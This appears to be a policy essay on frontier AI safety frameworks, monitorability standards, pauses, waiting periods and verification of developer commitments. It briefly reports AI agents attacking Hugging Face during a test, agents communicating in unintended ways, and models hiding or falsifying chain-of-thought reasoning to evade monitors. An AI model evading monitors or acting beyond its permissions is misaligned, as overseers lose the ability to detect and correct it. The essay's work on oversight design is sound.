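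Anthropic's policy unusually sets the company's own plans beside the measures it thinks the whole industry would need. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even a well-resourced attacker could get past the safeguards or steal the model's weights. It thinks this probably requires security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses of the model, and some policy work with governments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that if the industry-wide measures are what safety requires, anything less must be insufficient. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't commit to the stricter measures on its own, because less careful developers would then determine the pace of development.

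OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm much more precisely than the standard its safeguards must meet. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but the framework doesn't say how unlikely that harm has to be. OpenAI's staff are supposed to choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so the company may have numerical thresholds internally, but the framework gives none. The critic ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

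OpenAI had not yet written a standard for models at the Critical level. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the company then took, including isolated test environments, tighter network access, and a pause in any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company was therefore deciding how strict to be at about the worst time, when it already had such a model and wanted to sell it.

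The risk Google accepts can depend on what its rivals do. Its framework says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. This allows risk to creep up and lets the least careful developer lower Google's standard. OpenAI also lets itself relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model, but it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

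### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, found the same vagueness across the AI industry. The researchers turned practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to the frameworks of 12 companies. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

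Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that used, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the 12 companies.

| Area | What the criteria ask about | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers and tracing how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
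| Risk analysis and evaluation | Saying how much risk is tolerable and turning that into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specifying safeguards and checking that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Saying who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% |

The criteria measure a threshold with an indicator of risk, such as a test score, and its safety standard with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach its own, and the company should explain why that keeps the remaining risk within what it will tolerate. Few frameworks come close to meeting these criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and for loss of control, most described research directions instead of the safeguards the criteria asked for.

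These scores look surprisingly low beside METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which found safeguards for released models in all 12 frameworks, protection for weights in 11, and conditions for halting development in eight. The results differ because the grading study required more detail. METR counted whether a framework addressed a subject, while the grading study also marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most companies used for major steps such as a pause.

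A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because it may do more than it has promised in writing, though it could also do less. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that they looked for commitments without assessing their quality. Their benchmark is also demanding, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. The scores for Anthropic and Google are for earlier versions of their frameworks.

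The complaint about aviation doesn't apply to the peer ceiling of 54 percent, because at least one AI company has already made each of the promises behind it. The ceiling is three times the median score. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can improve without any scientific advance. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

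### Monitorability as a condition

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. For the first limit, it wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, or how reliably people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

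OpenAI now relies heavily on reading the chain of thought. For Astra, automated monitors read the model's written reasoning whenever it works as an agent, including in training and testing, and can call in security staff to interrupt it. This works well as long as a model has to write down its plan to carry out a difficult task, but badly if the model can do the important reasoning without writing it down or can write something misleading.

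Better pretraining makes it easier for a model to reason without writing its reasoning down, as Kaplan accepts. Monitorability is therefore closely tied to the perplexity limit OpenAI favours, because the improvement that brings a model to the limit also makes its reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki expects the main forms of alignment auditing to degrade further as models approach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models to become more aware of being tested or trained. Developers would then find it harder to tell why a model behaved well, just when they had more need to know.

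Monitorability can't be the whole standard. A monitor inside the company can't watch a stolen copy of the model, and detecting an attack is little help if nobody can stop it in time. OpenAI asks only that the criteria "focus" on monitorability, which leaves room for other conditions.

Pachocki's example of a successor suggests he doesn't expect chain-of-thought monitoring to last. As recently as August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed an expansion of this monitoring among its new safeguards. Pachocki doesn't say what would replace it. One candidate is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it rather than from what it writes. Anthropic plans to include such methods in its alignment assessments.

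He also doesn't say how good the successor must be. He asks for "a certain concrete milestone", and OpenAI's proposal gives no pass mark either. There are decent reasons to leave this open at first, since other developers would have to accept the pass mark and would suspect OpenAI of choosing one to suit its own monitors. Monitoring also takes considerable computing power. Constantin reported an overhead of about 20 percent for OpenAI's new system, so every developer has some interest in a low pass mark.

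Tests for monitorability already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on them, covering both conditions in which the model has no particular reason to hide anything and adversarial conditions. In the adversarial tests, evaluators examined whether Astra could control what it writes in its chain of thought and whether it could evade a monitor. Britain's AI Security Institute did a separate evaluation. Developers could agree on a minimum result for tests like these.

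Existing promises about monitoring mostly concern what the monitors will watch. OpenAI describes "universal monitoring" for Astra. Anthropic plans to have "eyes on everything" once AI can automate its research, by logging all critical development work and using AI systems to search the logs for problems. Complete coverage is necessary, because a monitor that catches 99 percent of bad behaviour but watches only 80 percent of the activity misses about 21 percent overall. It isn't sufficient, though, because a monitor that watches everything can still fail to detect most of the bad behaviour.

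### Giving "adequate monitoring" a number

Suppose a standard requires a developer to have "adequate monitoring" of the AI agents it uses internally. Nobody could show that the developer had failed. A version that it could fail might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

- Monitors watch every run by an agent, including runs in training and testing.
- An outside team prepares 299 independent cases in which an agent takes a forbidden action and tries to hide it. The developer doesn't see them beforehand.
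- The monitors detect every case and stop the agent within five minutes.
- They flag no more than 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs.

The standard limits false alarms because a monitor could avoid missing anything by flagging every run. At a company with a million runs a day, even this limit allows 1,000 false alarms a day, which is a lot for people to review.

The number 299 comes from the same kind of calculation as the 29 failures in a row that rule out a 10 percent success rate. If a monitor misses a share p of cases, its chance of catching a single case is 1 − p, and its chance of catching n independent cases in a row is:

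(1 − p)^n

A monitor that misses 5 percent of cases has a 0.95^59 chance of catching 59 in a row, or about 4.8 percent. A worse monitor has an even smaller chance. If a monitor does catch all 59, the evaluators can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below 5 percent. They chose a test that a monitor with a miss rate of 5 percent or more would pass less than one time in 20. The number of cases needed for any other miss rate is:

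n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

This gives 299 cases for a miss rate below 1 percent and 2,995 for one below 0.1 percent. Showing a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases.

Because the 59-case test allows no misses, a good monitor that misses only 1 percent of cases would still fail it about 45 percent of the time. The standard could allow one miss if the evaluators used more cases, either 93 to show a miss rate below 5 percent or 473 to show one below 1 percent. They must choose the number of cases in advance. The standard should also count every attempt, because a monitor that misses 5 percent of cases has about a 39 percent chance of passing the 59-case test at least once if the developer can try ten times with new cases.

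The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the evaluators write one scenario and change the file names 58 times, a monitor that catches one version will probably catch all 59, and the evaluators will learn about as much as they would from one case. The cases need different tasks, different forbidden actions and different ways of hiding those actions.

Even 299 varied cases may not resemble what happens in real use. Evaluators can stage only what they have thought of, and in July OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate that the company had not intended. Evaluators may also have to instruct or train an agent to misbehave, which can leave clues in its reasoning that would be absent if a model acted on its own. A model that recognises a staged case might hide its reasoning less carefully than it would in real use, or more carefully. The result therefore shows a miss rate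 below 1 percent only for cases like those in the test. Evaluators can make the test more like real use by basing cases on real incidents and by paying the outside team for each case that gets past the monitors. They can also search old logs for bad behaviour that the monitors missed, although they will never find all of it.

Pachocki's milestone could also have a number. Evaluators could select cases in which a chain-of-thought monitor does no better than chance because the written reasoning reveals nothing. A new method would count as a successor if it caught 299 of these cases in a row with no more false alarms than the standard allows. People might reasonably want a different number, but having one would make the disagreement specific.

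### Precise standards and vague ones

In its first policy, Anthropic set out specific safeguards for each level of capability and promised to pause if they weren't ready, as GovAI explains. Anthropic now says that listing the controls for future models proved "overly rigid". Its current policy instead describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument should cover.

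Some of the specific requirements in Anthropic's policy turned out badly. The policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one set three days late because its staff wanted to improve them. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, but in one domain the available tests couldn't establish it. Anthropic later dropped a rule under which a model's early ability to copy itself and survive would have triggered stronger safeguards, because it decided that this ability didn't need them. Anyone who writes a standard for a model that doesn't exist yet should expect mistakes like these. They can do harm if staff spend time satisfying an outdated rule while a new danger gets no attention.

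But the mistakes came to light because the rules were precise. Anthropic could see that it was three days late, had to explain why, and changed the interval to six months. Outsiders could also see a more important change in May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. It argued that few employees could do this and that jailbreaks were the more likely route to misuse. People can disagree with that reasoning because the standard had named the attackers it covered. If it had required only "appropriate security", Anthropic could have made the same decision without revising the standard.

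A vague standard also lets its author decide what it means when it has to be applied. Mowshowitz concludes that since Anthropic can change its policy at any time and judges its own arguments, "the central principle is trust". Anthropic partly agrees. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide whose arguments are adequate.

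The law can encourage developers to write vague standards. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of appropriate monitoring than a promise of a miss rate below 1 percent. Companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which its main framework leaves out, though OpenAI (2026) says that the main framework is still the foundation. A misaligned model could do much of its damage during internal use, but according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally.

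Each argument is right about a different part of a standard. Particular controls and tests go out of date quickly, so a developer should be free to replace them. The required result stays relevant for longer, because people will still want to know what share of bad behaviour a monitor misses after today's monitors are obsolete. A sensible standard would limit that share, let the developer choose the method and set a date for reviewing both. The developer could loosen the limit only before a model reached the alert threshold, and would have to publish the change and the reason for it. Once a model reached the threshold, the developer could only tighten the limit. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to settle its Critical standard before it had Astra.

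Some results are too rare or too dangerous to measure. Evaluators cannot stage 299 attempts by a hostile state to steal a model's weights, for example. A safety case suits these results better than an invented percentage, provided that the standard names an outside judge and specifies what the argument must prove. Developers have much less reason to leave out a number for monitoring, where evaluators can run hundreds of trials. The first number will probably be wrong, but a critic who thinks that missing 1 percent is too many can propose 0.1 percent, whereas "adequate" gives them no figure to dispute.

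## Deciding what stops, slows or waits when a threshold is crossed

When a model crosses a threshold and its developer can't meet the safety standard, the commitment must specify what the developer has to stop doing. People tend to call any such action a pause, from keeping one finished model off the market to halting all frontier development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that American politicians will soon want to slow AI down. He thinks that if nobody has worked out a careful way to do it, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

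### Five kinds of restriction

The mildest action is to withhold the model from the public. That keeps it from customers who would misuse it, but the company's own staff and agents can still use it, and thieves can still steal the weights. Most of the activity in the July attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a promise to withhold it would have done little to prevent the attack.

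A ban on internal use covers the agents that a company sets to work on its own systems. It has to extend to training and testing, because a model acts during both. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. Even with the wider ban, the company still has to guard the model's weights. The ban also keeps safety researchers from using the model to find out what is wrong with it.

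A developer that wants to keep using the model for other work can ban only its use in building successors. This ban targets recursive self-improvement and does nothing about customers who misuse the model or agents that break into other companies' computers. Research also continues with help from older models.

Stopping further training temporarily prevents a stronger model, but existing models remain as dangerous as before, and better tools can still make them more capable. A pause in training also achieves less if smaller experiments continue, because the developer can start the delayed run with better methods. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced in November, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues during the delay, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

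The broadest action is a ceiling, which forbids all work on models above a stated level of capability. It doesn't address danger from models just below the ceiling or from developers the rule doesn't cover. The ceiling also has to limit capability itself, because a cap on training compute wouldn't stop progress, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

A developer can also slow down without stopping, for example by using less of its computing power for research. Leicht calls this an input limit and finds it easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. He thinks a lasting slowdown would need input limits, safety standards that developers must meet, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time.

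The right action depends on the harm people fear. If they fear that a novice will use the model to make a weapon, the developer has to withhold release and protect the weights, but its own chemists can probably keep using the model. Withholding release does almost nothing to prevent runaway AI development, because the dangerous use happens inside the company.

### Four proposals

By December 2026 there were four main proposals. Amodei's November essay outlined an American law. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published two principles within hours of it. In August the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had offered four options, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as tentative. The fourth proposal is a conditional treaty between countries, which Otto (2024) set out in *Proposing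 the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What happens | Who decides | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | An agency can block its training or deployment | A qualified agency | The thresholds, and how much safety counts as matching |
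| OpenAI's principles | A developer wants to go past the next capability threshold | It must first show sufficient safeguards; a further limit applies to how far AI exceeds people | Not named | The limits, the judge and the penalty |
| AI Futures options | The government decides to slow the frontier | A pause, quotas for computing power, older models only for AI research, or a limit on risk | The government, with outside auditors | Settled numbers, and a dependable way to estimate risk |
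| Conditional treaty | AI comes too close to escaping human control | Countries halt potentially unsafe training | Public AI safety institutes | How close is too close |

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a body such as CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing. Under a separate principle, regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland quotes him as wanting "a well-defined administrative process" for such decisions. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that followed them could still be liable for harm.

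This is the clearest of the four on who has the power to say no. But an agency under pressure could set the thresholds so high that it never blocked anything, or accept any new safeguard as sufficient for any new capability. Writing numerical thresholds into the law would be worse, because the cut-off of 10^26 operations went out of date so quickly. Congress could instead set a temporary threshold that applies until the agency publishes its own, so that a delay wouldn't leave developers without a rule.

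OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people is unusual because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned model. The company reasons that something vastly beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. Better safeguards would therefore only partly justify raising the limit, and OpenAI also mentions growth in people's own abilities. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, fits this idea badly because a value of 0.70 doesn't indicate how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion.

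OpenAI accepts that applying its standards will take "some degree of judgment" but doesn't say whose. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Some of these gaps are natural in an invitation to other companies, which would have to help settle the missing details. Until they do, no developer is committed to stopping at any particular point.

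The AI Futures options include the most specific figures. Lifland and colleagues would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. After that, the government would choose one of two longer-lasting rules. The first would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research done in the open, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on capabilities. The second would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

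They would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how much danger each company creates. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1 percent a month. That sounds strict, but a company running at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11 percent:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.114

Otto's treaty also gives an example, a 0.002 percent yearly risk of losing control, which he says is the threshold people accept for nuclear reactors. The two examples differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Neither is a firm proposal, and they don't measure quite the same thing, but two groups that both fear human extinction would evidently stop developers at very different points.

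Under Otto's proposed treaty, at least the United States and China would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to loss of control. The safety institutes that several governments have set up would decide when AI had reached that point. A reader, harfe, complained that this leaves the crucial detail for later, and Otto agreed that others would have to work it out.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends using training compute to decide which models need oversight, auditing those models and the companies' security and governance, and giving a network of institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The proposals it reviews set the compute threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One would also reserve models above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit those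 above 2.5 × 10^25.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe. If a test were inconclusive, the institutes would let development continue under the first rule and pause it under the second, so a power to pause means little until a treaty specifies which rule applies.

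Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether anyone can judge how dangerous a model will be. Amodei prefers capability thresholds with matching safety measures to a limit on the computing power companies use for research, while Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers the limit. Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

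A model's general safety is hard to establish, and even the companies' own assessments rest on disputed arguments. A particular skill or safeguard is easier to assess because evaluators can test it hundreds of times, for example by checking whether a monitor catches a forbidden action. An auditor can check a quota for computing power without deciding whether a model is safe, but a quota slows harmless and dangerous work alike, and it has less effect as better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. A government could use quotas to control the overall pace of development and still block an individual model that fails a specific test.

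### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. He regards much of AI's current help with research as unremarkable, but thinks no company should let models build their successors with no human involved or able to understand the process. He proposes a waiting period after training, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. UA.News reports that the rule would have narrow exceptions for safety work, and that Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

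Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. According to Mynavi News, the company may still use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, and the wait gives human researchers time to study the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments, so Anthropic could also drop them.

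A simple model shows how much a wait would slow development. Suppose the next generation takes W days of work without any help from AI. The old model makes the work a times as fast, and the new one makes it b times as fast. During a wait of T days, the developer has only the old model, so it completes aT days' worth of the work. It then does the remaining W − aT with the new model:

time taken = T + (W − aT)/b = W/b + T(1 − a/b)

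Without a wait the generation would take W/b days, so the wait adds T(1 − a/b). If W is 240 days, the results are:

| How much AI speeds up the work | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model 1.7 times, new model 2 times | 120 days | 122.1 days | 129 days | 133.5 days |
| Old model 2 times, new model 5 times | 48 days | 56.4 days | 84 days | 102 days |

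The small jump is closer to the present, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A 90-day wait adds 13.5 days, or about 11 percent, after the small jump. After the large jump, it adds 54 days and more than doubles the time. If the new model were no better at research than the old one, the wait would add no time.

This is sensible for a rule meant to prevent runaway development. In the second example, the next generation would still take 90 days even if the new model could finish the work instantly. But the rule does little to slow AI from its current pace until a large jump occurs.

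Lengthening the wait helps only up to a point within a single generation. In the second example, an old model that doubles the speed of research can finish 240 days of work in 120 days on its own. A wait of more than 120 days therefore adds no further delay, and the most that a wait can add is 72 days. The nine-month rule in the AI Futures options would reach that maximum. Most of its additional effect would come from keeping developers several generations behind their newest model if generations became short.

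Lifland used a much more detailed model to estimate the effect over several generations. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

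Lifland assumes that the wait covers every improvement, but Amodei's version is weaker because it applies only to a "significantly" more capable model. If the law ignored any update that sped up research by less than 10 percent, a developer could go from a twofold to a fivefold speed-up in eleven updates of 9 percent each without ever waiting. To prevent this, the law should compare each update with the newest model that has completed a wait. It should also cover versions saved before training ends, because a developer could otherwise use one before the waiting period begins.

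Companies could also get around the rule through its exception for safety work, because a technique that helps a model notice its own mistakes may make it both safer and better at research. Lifland and colleagues propose a good remedy as part of their quota for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research, so any company that used it to improve its models would be sharing the improvement with its rivals. The same condition could apply to most of the work that a waiting period exempts, though some security work would have to stay secret.

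### Resuming work

A commitment to stop work should also specify how it can resume. Otherwise a developer can declare the problem solved whenever waiting becomes expensive, or opponents of AI can keep finding reasons to extend the halt. Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

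A fixed end date for a pause is easy to verify, but developers can spend the pause preparing to race, and it may end before anyone has made development safer. If a panel of experts had to approve the end, the length of the pause could depend more closely on the danger. But governments would have to decide what to ask the panel and might not accept its answer. Asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction within 25 years invites disagreement on many issues at once. Finke suggests that the panel could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics.

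Finke recommends a mixture for his example treaty, in which the limits would last for a fixed period while a new organisation, set up at the start, works out the conditions for safe development. This is reasonable when nobody yet knows the right conditions, but it needs a default in case the organisation hasn't agreed on them when the period ends. Whether the default is for the limits to continue or lapse, the side that benefits has an incentive to obstruct agreement. Continuing the limits for one further fixed term would give both sides a reason to finish.

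How fast development resumes also matters. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described the common worry that computers would keep improving during a pause and that companies would rush to use them when it ended. AI would then advance in a sudden jump, when it might otherwise have progressed gradually. Leicht still thinks halting AI and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

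The main worry is lifting every restriction on one day. Finke would raise the limit in steps. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, felipecalerof also favours adjustable restrictions, partly because nobody can predict exactly when slowing down will matter most. The essay proposes a hard cap on the computing power each company uses for research, with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs. A regulator could then loosen the cap a little and tighten it again if the results were bad.

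For a single company, the rule can be simpler. The commitment should name the evidence that would allow work to resume, an outsider who judges it, and how far the developer may then go before the next test. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would end its pause once a new federal agency was running and had clear rules. That condition is easier to check but less relevant, because an agency could have excellent rules before any developer had a model that met them.

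### Emergencies and rivals

Some exceptions are necessary. If a restricted model is the only one that can find a dangerous flaw in widely used software, keeping it switched off could cause the harm that the restriction was meant to prevent. But exceptions need limits, because a company could otherwise come to treat losing customers as an emergency. A commitment could allow a named team to use the model only to find such flaws, on isolated computers, for a few days at a time, with a record that outsiders can read afterwards. Nobody whose pay depends on the next release should grant the exception.

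Countries also want to be able to leave a treaty. Several arms treaties let a member withdraw if it explains what extraordinary events forced it to. Finke proposes the same rule, with four months' notice. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to match the leaders and began to build a data centre, members could react before it finished, because the fastest anyone has built such a centre is about four months. He admits that the notice period would be too long if construction became faster, and that countries may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate. The United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example.

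Companies have made it easier for themselves to get out of their commitments. OpenAI's framework, under the conditions described earlier, lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well."

The clause makes some sense when the danger is misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from an unprotected public model gains little from a second one. This reasoning fails for models that might act against people's wishes. Each additional misaligned model is a new danger, whatever the others are doing, so a rival's carelessness is not a reason for a company to monitor its own agents less.

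A better clause would therefore apply only to safeguards against misuse. It would take effect only after the rival had released its model and an outside evaluator had confirmed what the model can do and how weak its protections are. A company couldn't then use a rumour about a rival's internal model as a reason to go ahead. The relaxation would cover only the abilities the rival has already made available, and it would end if the rival fixed the problem.

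### The case for a ban

Many people think all of this is far too weak. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Sanders and Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had its rules in place. Companies that tried to evade the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar saying the bill would also immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where a driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator.

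The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom expects an existential catastrophe if AI development continues on its present path. It also reports that the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill is much firmer about penalties than Amodei's outline, but its threshold is hard to apply. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify because they write software and solve famous math problems, while a company could reply that they still fail at many things a child can do. The bill's other definition covers systems able to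 plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the harm people fear, but nobody could safely test for the full ability. The agency would need a lower trigger, such as the ability to seize and hold a large computer network.

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's outline but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. He expects that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk assessments without taking it seriously, and he wants Amodei to explain how mandatory testing would be enforced. His more basic objection is to Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risk very small. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be, or of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

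That objection is hard to answer. Amodei promises to stop but doesn't specify a trigger, which an if-then commitment is supposed to supply. He could fix this by naming a result that would change his mind, such as a model that keeps deceiving its overseers after several serious attempts to train the behaviour out. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz goes further and argues that every plan he knows of for superintelligence either hands control to AI or is at least as bad, and he would rather nobody built it.

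Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the outline's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is partly right, because a 90-day wait sets a minimum length for each generation but still allows generations to become much shorter than they are now. Amodei can fairly reply that the agency could lengthen the wait or block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he pointed out that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

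### Lost benefits and China

The opposite complaint is that slowing AI would lead to more deaths. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, even the delay of three and a half to five months that Lifland expects from a waiting period would make cures arrive too late for some patients, and the many years of slowdown that Lifland favours would make them arrive too late for far more.

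A limit on new models would still leave the existing ones in use. 80,000 Hours argues that people are nowhere near making the most of them and that today's models alone could transform medicine and the economy. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* discusses the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause together for a couple of years, and predicts that existing abilities could support years of growth, given enough data centres. A quota that moved computing power from research to customers might speed up some of the benefits. But a long slowdown would delay any cure that only a stronger model could find, and people have to weigh that delay against the danger the slowdown is meant to reduce.

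One objection is that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China's government. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance.

Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if China had to advance the frontier by itself. Leicht doubts that mentioning China is still enough to stop American politicians from acting alone.

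The strength of the objection depends on the length of the delay. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, or roughly 210 days. In the example with a large jump, a 90-day wait adds 54 days. If China didn't slow down at all, that would use up about a quarter of the lead, and four such generations would use up all of it. The United States could therefore adopt a waiting period or a short halt for better safeguards on its own and still keep a lead, at least for a generation or two. It couldn't do so through a pause lasting years unless China joined in or slowed down as well. Lifland accepts this. He wants talks to follow an American pause, but if they failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

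## Checking that the developer did what it promised

If someone at Anthropic used a new model for research on its successor on day five of the company's promised 14-day wait, outsiders would have no way of noticing. The model would be running on Anthropic's computers for its own staff, and few other people might know it existed. Outsiders can't check much of what developers promise, so someone has to go inside the company to do it.

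### What a checker has to establish

A checker needs to know whether the developer ran its test properly, reported the result, put working safeguards in place and took the required action.

| What the developer should have done | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test properly | The exact version of the model, the settings, the number of attempts and the transcripts, or a chance to repeat the test | The developer; outsiders can repeat a test only on models they can use |
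| Reported the result | A log of every test run, including abandoned ones, to compare with the published figures | The developer |
| Put working safeguards in place | Records of which safeguards are switched on, and determined attempts to get past them | The developer, for internal safeguards; anyone with the skill can attack the public ones |
| Taken the required action | Records of which models ran, for whom and for what work | The developer, unless the action was to keep a model off the market |

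The developer holds nearly all of this evidence, and the checker often has to look for what is missing. If a developer runs a test five times and publishes only the lowest score, that score is genuine, but the checker would need a complete log to find the other four.

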